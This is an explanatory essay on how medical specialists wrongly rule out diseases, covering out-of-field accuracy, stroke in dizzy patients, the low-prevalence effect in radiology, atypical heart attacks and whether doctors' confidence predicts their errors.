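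In medicine, estimates of how much worse doctors do outside their own field vary widely. Sanky, Gentile and colleagues (2023), in *Education Research*, gave trainees in neurology and internal medicine five exam-style questions from each field. The internal medicine trainees averaged 3.8 correct answers in their own field and only 1.9 in neurology. But the neurology questions were probably harder, since the neurology trainees averaged only 2.85 on them (57%, against 38% for the internal medicine trainees). The gap was wider in *The Diagnostic Yield of the Multidisciplinary Discussion in Patients With COVID-19 Pneumonia*, in which a pulmonologist diagnosed 20 of 27 cases correctly and a non-pulmonologist 11. The exact size of that gap means little, because there were so few cases and all of them involved a new disease.

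Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found hardly any gap between specialists and outsiders on an online platform where doctors and students solve written teaching cases. On 166 specialty cases, specialists from the matching field were right 66.3% of the time, compared with 63.9% for users from other fields, a difference well within the margin of error. The scoring was generous, because an answer counted as correct if any of the user's top three diagnoses matched. Whoever wrote each case had also already picked out the important facts from the history, examination and tests. Knowing what to ask and look for is probably a large part of a specialist's advantage, and a written case removes much of the need for that skill.

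In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were working towards one, answered about 65% correctly. People with similar training in other fields answered about 34% correctly, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Random guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. The question writers were trying to stump outsiders, so the gap is larger than it would be on ordinary questions.

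The 34% is also a poor measure of how well these validators could have ruled out wrong answers, because people with the same score can differ widely in how often they exclude the right one. A validator who can safely discard one wrong option on every question and guesses among the other three would average 33%. So would a colleague who knows the answer to one question in nine and guesses blindly on the rest. If both had to cross out one option per question, the first would never cross out the right answer, while the second would do so on about 22% of the questions.

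### Pulling cases in and pushing them away

When specialists misjudge an unfamiliar case, they seem to err towards diagnoses from their own field. In *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003), Hashem, Chi and Friedman asked 32 qualified specialists from four branches of internal medicine to think aloud as they each worked through four patient cases. The specialists came up with more possible diagnoses inside their own field than outside it, and gave those inside it higher probabilities. Hashem, Chi and Friedman call this a tendency to "pull" cases towards one's specialty.

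This bias leads experts to claim cases that don't belong to their field, not to reject cases that do. A cardiologist who overestimates the chance of heart disease will suspect it in patients who don't have it, but she will seldom dismiss it in patients who do. Suppose she clears every patient whose chance of heart disease she puts below 2%. If she habitually doubles the true chance, she will clear only patients whose true chance is below 1%. She will raise more false alarms, but when she judges that a case is outside her field, she is more likely to be right.

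The same bias makes it more dangerous for specialists to rule out diseases outside their field. If a patient has a blood clot in the lung and a cardiologist mistakenly settles on heart disease, she will probably stop looking for a clot, and may well say that the lungs are not the problem. A specialist who is strongly biased toward her own field could therefore be very reliable when she rules out a disease in that field, but quite unreliable when she rules out one in a colleague's.

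The Scottish neurologists described earlier fit this pattern. Their miss rate was about 0.2%, but they diagnosed a neurological disease in about 0.9% of the patients with a functional disorder (ten of roughly 1,150). Both rates are so low that the difference amounts to a few patients, and neurologists have good reasons besides bias to fear missing a tumour more than overdiagnosing one.

*Sensitivity for multimorbidity* (Hausmann, Kiesel and colleagues, 2019) seems at first to show the opposite, with misses far outnumbering false alarms. In the study, 74 Swiss doctors (GPs, psychiatrists and hospital residents) watched short films of an actor playing patients with either one illness or two. The paired illnesses were both bodily, both mental, or mixed, such as multiple sclerosis with depression. After each part of a film, the doctors listed possible diagnoses and rated their confidence in each.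 Among the answers that were firm enough to count, doctors diagnosed only one illness in 71% of the two-illness cases, and diagnosed two in 7% of the one-illness cases.

Hausmann and colleagues also measured how well the doctors told the two kinds of patient apart. They used a statistic called *d′* ("d-prime"), which is zero for somebody who is guessing and rises as the person separates the two kinds better. With *z* as the function that turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve,

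*d′* = *z*(1 − miss rate) − *z*(false alarm rate).

The average *d′* was 1.43 when both illnesses were in the doctor's own field and 0.84 when the pair was mixed. If we assume a false alarm rate of 7% in both situations, these values imply that doctors missed the second illness in about 52% of own-field cases and 74% of mixed ones.

This is weaker evidence about fields than it looks, because the mixed cases were the unfamiliar ones for both GPs and psychiatrists and may have been harder for everyone. The crossed design of the heart and lung experiment largely avoids this problem. The residents are a partial check, because they did about equally well on both kinds of case, but many of them may have had special training in patients with several illnesses. The scoring also kept false alarms low, because a wrong diagnosis counted only if the doctor was at least 95% confident in it, while a right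 one counted at 55%.

More importantly, doctors in this experiment "missed" a disease by not mentioning it, which is different from considering it and ruling it out. A psychiatrist who diagnosed depression without mentioning multiple sclerosis may have stopped after finding one good explanation, which is a common way to overlook a disease. The 71% also includes cases inside the doctors' own fields, so it mostly reflects a habit of looking for a single illness and is weak evidence about whether doctors tend to reject diagnoses.

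Doctors complain that their colleagues push patients onto other teams, a practice known in hospital slang as "turfing". The receiving team often regards the request as inappropriate. Sanky and colleagues suggest that two mistaken beliefs underlie these disputes. As doctors specialise, they come to think that what they know is common knowledge and that unfamiliar cases are beyond their scope. The second belief makes false denials more likely, since a doctor may say "not my field" simply because a case looks strange to her.

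Their survey supports the first belief better than the second. Neurology trainees thought internal medicine trainees should know more neurology than they probably did. In the first group of 23 trainees, the neurologists were also less willing than the internists to agree that the internal medicine scenarios deserved a consultation, averaging 2.69 on the rating scale against the internists' 3.22. A later group of 42 showed a similar gap, but it was not statistically significant. These results don't show how often doctors turned away patients who belonged in their specialty, and refusing a consultation can be correct.

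In interviews, the trainees said that workload affected the quality of consultations and that senior doctors sometimes requested consultations to reduce their own liability. One trainee explained the lack of interest in other teams' problems by saying "they're not our patients". Hashem, Chi and Friedman's experiment didn't include these pressures, because a specialist who claimed a case didn't have to find the patient a bed. Laboratory studies are therefore likely to detect specialists' tendency to claim cases for their own field but miss the pressures to turn cases away.

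Scott and Campbell (2018), in *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses*, a commentary on Australian practice, write that a specialist may order too many tests for fear of missing a one-in-a-thousand disease in her own field, which would damage her reputation. But she may also decide that a puzzling problem "does not appear to be a joint or muscle problem" and send the patient to a neurologist on a best guess. Scott and Campbell compare the resulting chain of referrals to pass the parcel. They also cite an audit of 120 letters in which specialists replied to GPs about diagnostic problems. Only 69 of the letters gave a specific diagnosis.

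Whether a specialist leans toward or away from diagnosing a disease in her own field probably depends on the consequences of saying "yes". She should lean toward it when she is only giving an opinion, the symptoms are ambiguous, and people would blame her for missing the disease. She should lean away from it when "yes" means taking over a time-consuming patient, the ward is full, and another team could plausibly take the case. A cardiologist could therefore miss heart disease at different rates in an outpatient clinic and on call at three in the morning, even though her knowledge is the same. This is a prediction, since no study mentioned here has measured that difference.

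### Ruling out stroke in a dizzy patient

Diagnosing dizziness provides a more direct test, because doctors from different specialties use the same bedside examination to rule out stroke. Most patients with sudden, lasting vertigo have a harmless inner-ear problem, but some are having a stroke at the back of the brain. Early scans are poor at detecting these strokes. An MRI in the first 24 hours detects only 77% of them, according to the SGEM (2020), a podcast that reviews research in emergency medicine.

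Neurologists developed the HINTS examination. The doctor turns the patient's head sharply to see whether the eyes stay on target, looks at the direction of any nystagmus (involuntary jerking of the eyes), and covers each eye in turn to check whether the two are level. Interpreting the examination is harder than performing it. In a patient with continuous vertigo, eyes that slip off target during the head turn suggest a problem in the inner ear. A normal response is more worrying because it suggests that the inner ear is working and the fault is in the brain.

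*Can Emergency Physicians Accurately Rule Out a Central Cause of Vertigo* (Ohle et al., 2020) combined five studies with 617 patients. Neurologists and neuro-ophthalmologists missed 3.3% of strokes and other brain causes, and raised a false alarm in 5.2% of the other patients. In the one study whose examiners included both emergency doctors and neurologists, the miss rate was 17% and the false alarm rate was 56%. If a quarter of patients have a brain cause, about 1.1% of the specialists' all-clears would be wrong, compared with about 11% of the mixed group's.

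In the mixed group, false alarms rose even more than misses, so the examiners were much worse at telling the two kinds of patient apart, not simply too ready to say "no". The figures correspond to a fall in *d′* from about 3.5 to 0.8.

The evidence doesn't show that emergency doctors are bad at this examination. According to The SGEM (2022), only one of the three examiners in the mixed study was an emergency doctor. Nakatsuka, Molloy and Kaski (2022), in *The HINTS examination and STANDING algorithm in acute vestibular syndrome*, describe the examiners as fellowship-trained in vascular neurology. The estimated miss rate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 6% to 37%.

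The false alarms may have more to do with which patients were tested than with which doctors tested them. *Diagnostic Errors in the Acutely Dizzy Patient* points out that the mixed study included people without nystagmus, for whom HINTS was never properly validated. People whose inner ear is healthy, or whose vertigo has already stopped, usually keep their eyes on target when the doctor turns their head. HINTS counts that as a sign of stroke, so testing these patients increases false alarms.

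Outsiders often use a test on the wrong patients. *Improper performance of HINTS exam in emergency physicians* (2025) examined 146 cases in which emergency doctors had used HINTS. It rated the patient unsuitable for the test in 71% of them, usually because the patient had no nystagmus. A doctor can learn the test's three steps from a video, but also needs the specialist's knowledge of when to use them. The same problem could arise whenever experts use another field's test to rule something out.

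Training seems to remove much of the difference. Nakatsuka and colleagues combined two Italian studies in which 11 emergency doctors examined 450 patients using STANDING, a similar four-step method. The doctors had four or five hours of lectures, practical workshops and 10 to 15 supervised examinations, and those in one study also spent four weeks with a specialist. They missed 4% of brain causes and raised false alarms in 12% of the other patients, close to the neurologists' results with HINTS.

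That 4% may be too low. It represents about two misses among only 51 patients with a brain cause, and only 37 of the study's 450 patients had an MRI scan. For most of the others, the researchers relied on follow-up and other clinical information, so they could have overlooked small strokes. *Differentiating central from peripheral causes of acute vertigo in an emergency setting* (Gerlier and colleagues, 2021) used a stronger check. Trained emergency doctors performed both HINTS and STANDING, and according to Nakatsuka and colleagues, who described the study while it was still under way, every patient had an MRI. *Can We Detect Central Vertigo on Exam?* (Hogan, 2021) reports that the doctors had very high sensitivity with both methods.

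The table shows these results as error rates. The last column assumes that a quarter of the patients have a brain cause. The third row comes from *Diagnostic accuracy of the physical examination in emergency department patients* (2023), a larger review that pooled 14 studies of HINTS.

| Examiners | Test | Miss rate | False alarm rate | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurologists and neuro-ophthalmologists | HINTS | 3.3% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
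| Mixed group, one study | HINTS | 17% | 56% | 11% |
| All examiners, 14 studies | HINTS | 7.1% | 17% | 2.8% |
| Trained emergency doctors, two studies | STANDING | 4% | 12% | 1.5% |

For ruling out this disease, then, a doctor's specialty seems to matter less than whether she has practised on the right patients. But an emergency doctor who has done 15 supervised examinations has, in effect, brought a small part of neurology into her own field. We can't tell from her results how well she would rule out a neurological disease she hadn't practised on. Sanky and colleagues' survey gives reason to doubt that training brings broader benefits. After their hospital introduced a two-week neurology placement for internal medicine trainees, a later group still answered only 2.04 of the five neurology questions correctly on average, compared with 1.90 before.

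The miss rate and the false omission rate for stroke in dizzy patients differ widely, as they did for chest pain. *Leadership Perceptions, Educational Struggles and Barriers, and Effective Modalities for Teaching Vertigo* cites an estimate that emergency doctors misdiagnose 35% of the strokes that cause dizziness, and a finding that only one in 500 patients sent home with a diagnosis of dizziness or vertigo has a stroke diagnosed within a month. An emergency doctor who hears only about the patients she sent home could reasonably believe she is very good at ruling out strokes, even if she misses about a third of the ones she sees.

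## Why are rare and atypical cases the ones wrongly ruled out?

The strokes that emergency doctors miss in dizzy patients are both rare and atypical. Few dizzy patients are having a stroke, and few strokes have dizziness as their main symptom. Each of these makes a wrong "no" more likely. When a disease is rare among the patients an expert sees, she is right to demand stronger evidence before diagnosing it, but more of the real cases then fall short of that standard. An atypical case lacks the signs doctors usually use to recognise the disease, so there is less evidence to begin with.

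### How a sensible rule misses rare cases

Suppose a cardiologist could sum up everything she knows about a patient in one score for the strength of the evidence for heart disease. Patients without heart disease score 0 on average and patients with it score 2. Within each group, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves overlap, so no rule can separate the groups perfectly. She can only choose a threshold and say "cardiac" for scores above it and "not cardiac" for scores below it.

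If she thinks a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, she should say "cardiac" whenever heart disease is more likely than not. At a score of *x*, the heart disease curve is *e*^(2*x* − 2) times as high as the other one. Multiplying this by the odds of heart disease before the examination, *p*/(1 − *p*) for a base rate *p*, gives the odds after it. Those odds are even when

*x* = 1 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/2,

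which is therefore the best threshold. It rises as the disease becomes rarer.

| Base rate | Best threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | False omission rate | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% | 6% | 93% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% | 0.9% | 99% |

Among 1,000 patients of whom half have heart disease, she makes about 159 errors. If only 100 have it, she raises her threshold and makes 70 errors, of which 54 are misses and 16 are false alarms. If she had left her threshold at 1, she would have missed only 16 patients but wrongly suspected 143. Raising the threshold more than halves her errors, but it also makes her miss most of the people with heart disease. Her ability to tell the two groups apart, the *d′* of the previous section, is 2 throughout.

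At a base rate of 1%, her "no" is almost worthless. It lowers a patient's chance of heart disease from 1% to 0.9%.

Most doctors would consider a missed heart attack worse than an unnecessary test. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at a base rate of 10% goes back to 1. The miss rate is then 16%, and only 2% of "no" answers are wrong. But the share of correct verdicts drops from 93% to 84%, so judging experts by overall accuracy rewards them for using a threshold that misses more rare cases.

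### Searching for things that are seldom there

People behave somewhat like the model, although real experts don't calculate thresholds. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for a target in cluttered pictures similar to baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

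In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether specialists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal screening work of 14 breast radiologists, gradually enough that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read were cancers. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session.

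The 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic were visible. In the later session, all six readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than the base rate, however. Radiologists in the experimental session knew that a false alarm wouldn't bring a woman back for a needless biopsy, so they had little reason to avoid one. The threshold model also explains only part of the result. False alarms fell only from 27% in the session to 20% in the clinic, which could be chance. Calculated from these figures, *d′* was about 1.8 in the session and 1.4 in the clinic, so the radiologists may have read the images less well in the clinic as well as demanding more evidence. It's hard to be sure with only 50 cancers, each read once in the clinic.

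A Swedish study with more cancers found a clearer change in threshold. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 mammograms from routine screening, half of them from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. The original screeners had missed 39% of the cancers and raised false alarms for 2% of the other women. Three radiologists who reread the mammograms without knowing how many showed cancer missed 19% and raised false alarms for 33%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common and lowered their thresholds without meaning to. But the radiologists were not the original screeners, and they had no earlier images or patient histories. When they read the mammograms again with an AI tool set to match ordinary screening, their miss rate rose to 25% and their false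 alarm rate fell to 14%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers required much stronger evidence before reporting one, while their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true increase in the evidence required is probably smaller than the pooled estimate, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished. More than half of the eligible comparisons were left out because they lacked the necessary data.

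Immediate feedback made the shift toward answering "no" larger. When targets are rare, feedback mostly confirms the searcher's "no" answers, which encourages her to keep giving them. Doctors seldom get feedback that quickly, so laboratory studies may exaggerate how readily they adapt. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested 21 people, most of them medical technologists, on images of normal and cancerous blood cells. When the share of cancerous cells fell from 50% to 20%, they raised their thresholds for calling a cell cancerous only if they received feedback after each answer, and they did so less than novices.

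But the professionals were reluctant to call a cell cancerous even before they received any feedback. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the professionals acquired this reluctance in workplaces where such cells are rare. If so, an expert who moves to a clinic where the disease is more common may keep the threshold that suited her usual patients, and miss more cases than she needs to.

Some experiments have found that the base rate of abnormalities doesn't affect radiologists' accuracy. David Gur and colleagues reported this in 2003 from a laboratory study. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, 22 radiologists read the same 30 chest images after being told different things about how many were abnormal. They spent longer on each image when they expected more disease, but their accuracy did not measurably change. Both studies used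 a measure of accuracy that covers all possible thresholds, so a radiologist could become more reluctant to report an abnormality without her score changing. Evans and colleagues point out that when Gur and colleagues later reanalysed their data, they found a change in the radiologists' confidence that would fit such a shift.

Other researchers accept that people miss targets more often when they are rare, but dispute the reason. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argue that many misses are slips of the finger. Their volunteers looked for tools among everyday objects. Those who could not change an answer missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 31% when 2% did. Those who could press a key to correct their previous answer missed 4% and 10%, respectively. They had evidently noticed many of the tools but pressed "absent"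 out of habit. Such slips can hardly explain most missed cancers, since the volunteers took less than three seconds per picture and a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention.

Most remedies for missing rare targets have failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the picture they haven't looked at (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Adding pictures with known targets works better, probably because it makes targets seem more common. Students looking for a rare letter T found it more often when Becker and colleagues scattered 50 such pictures through the task, and false alarms stayed rare. But when students had to look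 for two letters, the benefit depended on how often each one appeared in the added pictures.

An earlier version of this method, which used short bursts of common targets, also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases was no better at finding cancers than having two people screen each image.

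A disease can be fairly common while one of its forms is very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a luggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They had far less practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, the paper behind these figures, gives a medical parallel in architectural distortion, a sign of possible breast cancer. It appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, while about 0.5% show cancer. A radiologist may be well practised at finding breast cancer and still have little experience of this form of it.

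### Heart attacks and strokes that look like something else

In the threshold model, atypical cases have lower scores. Suppose some patients with heart disease score 1 on average instead of 2. If the cardiologist sets her threshold at 2.1, which is best for a base rate of 10%, she will miss 86% of them, compared with 54% of typical patients. Even if she lowers her threshold to 1, she will miss half of the atypical patients.

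The two causes often act together. A woman of 75 who feels sick but has no chest pain gives her doctor little direct evidence of a heart attack. Few people who come in feeling sick are having one, so the doctor also has good reason to consider it unlikely from the start.

Around 30% of heart attacks occur without chest pain, according to de Barros e Silva, Soeiro and colleagues (2026) in *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction*. *Typical and atypical presentations of myocardial infarction* classed 106 of 267 heart attacks (39.7%) as atypical. The most common complaints in that group were feeling generally unwell, shortness of breath and abdominal pain. *Clinical Impact of Atypical Chest Pain and Diabetes Mellitus* found that patients with atypical chest pain in a Korean registry were older and more often women, reached hospital and received treatment later, and were more likely to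 die.

Canto, Shlipak and colleagues (2000), in *Prevalence, Clinical Characteristics, and Mortality Among Patients With Myocardial Infarction Presenting Without Chest Pain*, found the same pattern among about 435,000 American heart attack patients. A third had no chest pain when they arrived. Doctors diagnosed a definite heart attack on admission in 22% of these patients, compared with 50% of those with chest pain. In hospital, 23% of the patients without chest pain died, compared with 9% of the others.

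Late diagnosis doesn't explain all the extra deaths, because patients without chest pain were about seven years older on average and more often had heart failure already. Registries also include only heart attacks that someone eventually recognised, so they probably understate how many are atypical.

Some classic signs of a heart attack are weaker guides than their reputation suggests. The Korean study cites a review of research from 1970 to 2005 in which pain spreading to the right arm or shoulder multiplied the odds of a heart attack by 4.7, while pain spreading to the left arm multiplied them by only 2.3. For a patient with a 10% chance of a heart attack, the first sign would raise the chance to about 34% and the second to about 20%. A doctor who rules out a heart attack because the pain spreads to the right is treating a sign that makes one more likely as evidence against it.

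The chance of missing a stroke also depends heavily on the symptom. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US government, estimated that emergency departments miss about 17% of all strokes but about 40% of those that cause dizziness or vertigo. The odds of a miss were roughly 14 times as high with dizziness as with motor symptoms such as weakness in an arm or leg.

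The differences between diseases were even larger. By the same review's estimates, emergency departments miss about 1.5% of heart attacks but more than half of spinal abscesses, pockets of infection that can press on the spinal cord. A spinal abscess is rare and often starts as back pain, which is very common and usually harmless. But rarity and misleading symptoms probably don't explain the whole difference, because the tests differ too. Doctors can check for a heart attack with a quick blood test and an electrocardiogram, while confirming a spinal abscess usually takes an MRI scan, which few people with back pain get on their first visit.

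Emergency doctors' organisations strongly criticised the review, mainly for its national totals. It estimated that 5.7% of American emergency visits end in a wrong diagnosis and that about 250,000 people a year die as a result. The overall error rate came from three studies in Canada, Spain and Switzerland with fewer than 2,000 patients in total, and the estimate of deaths came from one death among 503 Canadian patients. The critics were right that one death cannot support a national figure. The comparison between diseases is more reliable because it draws on separate studies of each disease, and its figure for heart attacks is close to the 1.3% from the Californian records described earlier.

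### Stopping too soon

An expert who finds a plausible explanation may stop looking for others. Doctors call this premature closure. It does little harm when the obvious explanation is right, as it usually is for common diseases with typical symptoms. The errors therefore mostly affect patients with a rarer disease or a second one.

In *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*, Crowley, Legowski and colleagues (2012) gave pathologists up to 40 microscope cases of rare skin diseases and used software to record each finding and diagnosis the pathologists entered. The software flagged premature closure when a pathologist proposed a diagnosis, closed the case without recording further evidence, and gave a wrong or incomplete answer. Premature closure was one of the two most common of the eight biases studied, and about half of all diagnostic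 errors involved at least one bias.

However, that definition counts only cases where stopping early led to a mistake. Pathologists may have stopped just as early in many other cases and been right, so the experiment doesn't show how risky the habit is. For two other shortcuts, the software counted successes as well as failures, and the successes were at least as common.

Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for overlooking a second abnormality after finding the first. *Why we still miss breast cancers* gives the example of a radiologist who finds a suspicious spot in one breast and overlooks a cancer in the other. In an experiment by Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, twenty radiologists read 64 chest images twice, once with an artificial lung nodule added and once without. The nodule made them more reluctant to report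 other abnormalities, but it did not make them worse at telling which images contained them. It did not shorten their search either, so such misses don't seem to come from stopping early.

Experts can also overlook a disease that nobody asked them to look for. *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT* identified 84 breast cancers on chest scans taken before the patients were diagnosed. The original radiologists had not reported 64% of them. Three radiologists who reread the scans did far better, with accuracies between 81% and 90%, but they knew the patients had later been diagnosed with breast cancer.

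In a laboratory version of this problem, reported in *How did I miss that?*, volunteers searched for particular objects and, at the same time, for anything belonging to certain categories. When the category targets were the rarer kind, volunteers missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the particular objects. If a chest scan report doesn't mention the breasts, the next doctor may easily mistake the omission for a judgment that there is no breast cancer.

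### The patient whom every specialist clears

Atypical cases are especially hard to catch when several specialists each rule out diseases in their own field. For example, a woman with fatigue, breathlessness and aching joints might have an unusual form of heart disease that a cardiologist wrongly rules out. A lung specialist, a rheumatologist and a neurologist then correctly rule out diseases in their own fields. Their answers don't reveal the cardiologist's mistake, because they would have been the same if her heart had been healthy.

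Suppose 1,000 patients see all four specialists. Each specialist's field accounts for a different 200 of them, and the remaining 200 have no disease in any of the four fields. Each specialist misses 10% of the cases in her own field and never raises a false alarm. She gives 820 "no" answers, of which 20 (2.4%) are wrong, so she could reasonably conclude from her own record that her "no" is safe. But 280 patients hear "no" from all four specialists, and 80 of them (29%) have a disease that one of the four missed.

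A fifth opinion from a field to which none of these patients belonged would not help, because it would add another correct "no" for all 280 and leave the 29% unchanged. If the doctors knew that a patient's illness lay in one of the four fields, they could tell from four "no" answers that somebody was wrong, but not who. The best guess would be the field with the most misses, but to identify it they would need each field's base rate and miss rate, which the specialists' answers don't include. The same pattern can arise when specialists check an AI system's answers by elimination.

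Some people with rare diseases probably have the correct diagnosis wrongly ruled out. Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 6,500 people across Europe for *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays of people living with a rare disease* and found that diagnosis took nearly five years on average from the first symptoms. Long delays were more common among people who had consulted many health professionals, although people who search longer naturally see more professionals.

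The survey doesn't show how often the right specialist saw the patient and ruled out the disease. Some of the delay came before the first appointment, and some people may never have reached the right clinic. In *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review of the causes of diagnostic error, Yen, Epling and colleagues (2026) note that poor access to referrals can leave patients waiting or send them to an unsuitable specialist. The average also covers only people who eventually got a diagnosis, so it leaves out those whose disease is still unrecognised after every specialist has cleared them.

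## Can experts tell when their "no" is unsafe?

When every specialist clears a patient and one of them is wrong, the patient would be safer if that specialist had said "I'm not sure". Doctors doubt their wrong answers more often than their right ones, but the difference is modest. In one experiment, experienced doctors would probably have sought help with about three quarters of their wrong diagnoses and nearly half of their right ones. Most of this research measured doctors' confidence when diagnosing a condition, so it is only indirect evidence about their confidence when ruling one out.

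### Confidence on harder cases

In an experiment published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2013, Meyer and colleagues asked 118 American general internists to diagnose four written cases, two fairly easy and two hard. The doctors received each case in stages and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 at each stage. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4.

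These figures don't measure overconfidence exactly, because a doctor who gives a rating of 6.4 isn't necessarily claiming to be right 64% of the time. But that doesn't explain why the ratings barely moved when accuracy fell by nine tenths. The more confident doctors also requested fewer tests. *Bold and Wrong*, a summary from the medical liability insurer CRICO, reports that the doctors generally did not ask for more tests or consultations on the harder cases, although they did ask for more reference material.

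Only two cases were hard, and both may have been unusually misleading. The medical interns in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* did somewhat better. Their accuracy fell from 65% on easy cases to 40% on difficult ones, and their confidence fell too, from 6.3 to 5.4. But on the difficult cases, the more confident interns were hardly more accurate than the others. Differences in confidence accounted for about 2% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 18% on the easy cases.

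Doctors seem to notice when a case takes effort. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, students and doctors matched images of skin conditions to diagnoses. They were less confident in their slower answers, which were also less often right.

*Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* recorded how sure residents (doctors in specialist training) were of their exclusions and final diagnoses in 55 cases. The residents rated 54% of the diseases they excluded "practically impossible", the lowest score available, and 67% of their final diagnoses "practically certain", the highest. A senior doctor agreed with 93% of the final diagnoses, so much of this certainty may have been justified. But agreement on the final diagnosis doesn't show that each exclusion was right, and the senior doctor could have made the same mistake as the resident.

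### How many errors a doubt would catch

*Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?* (Friedman, Gatti and colleagues, 2005) measured doctors' confidence by asking how likely they were to seek help with a case, because doubt protects a patient only if the doctor acts on it. The study gave nine difficult cases each to 72 medical students, 72 residents and 72 faculty internists, and counted an answer as correct if the true diagnosis was anywhere on the doctor's list.

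Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct* (2005) adds figures for estimating how many errors this kind of doubt would catch. The faculty were right in 50% of cases, and their confidence didn't match their accuracy in 36%. In about 36% of those mismatches, the doctor was confident and wrong, and in the rest she was right but would have sought help. Out of 100 cases, then, faculty were confidently wrong in about 13 and needlessly unsure in about 23. They had doubts about the other 37 or so of their 50 errors.

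The same calculation for each group gives the rates below. The students' figures are less exact because their accuracy has to be inferred from the overall average.

| Group | Diagnoses that were wrong | Wrong diagnoses the doctor doubted | Right diagnoses the doctor doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 50% | 74% | 46% |
| Residents | 56% | 73% | 50% |
| Students | About 74% | About 93% | About 63% |

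The faculty were wrong more often when they doubted a diagnosis (about 62% of the time) than when they didn't (32%). But a colleague who trusted every diagnosis that a faculty member felt sure of would still often have been misled.

*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, a later experiment, found even less difference. Residents wanted to consult extra resources for 68% of their wrong diagnoses and 59% of their right ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Helping only the doctors who asked would have caught few more errors than helping the same number chosen at random.

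### Doubt about real patients

Doctors may be unusually unsure or unusually careless about written cases, because no patient is at risk. Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001), in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, compared the certainty of diagnoses in an intensive care unit with the autopsy results of 126 patients who died there. They graded certainty from the medical records, so it may not match how sure the doctors felt. Autopsies revealed a missed condition that would probably have changed the treatment in 8.7% of patients whose diagnosis was graded completely certain, 10.0% of those graded slightly uncertain and 10.5% of those graded very uncertain.

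These percentages represent five, three and four patients. If the unit had rechecked every uncertain diagnosis, it would have re-examined 54% of the patients and caught seven of the twelve errors (58%), about as many as it would have caught by rechecking the same number of patients at random. But with only twelve errors, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

Podbregar and colleagues probably went too far in concluding that no level of certainty predicted the autopsy findings. In an earlier summary of the study, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001), autopsy fully confirmed 60.3% of the completely certain diagnoses, 40.0% of the slightly uncertain ones and 34.2% of the very uncertain ones. The summary reports these differences as statistically insignificant, but a standard chi-squared test on the patient counts implied by these percentages gives a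 p-value of about 0.03. More certain diagnoses therefore seem to have been more likely to be complete, even if certainty didn't predict the most harmful errors.

Asking doctors how hard a case is may predict their accuracy better than asking how confident they are. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a study of facial skin cancer, accuracy roughly followed the difficulty ratings but not the confidence ratings. Many participants who said they were "not confident" about lesions they rated "easy" classified them all correctly.

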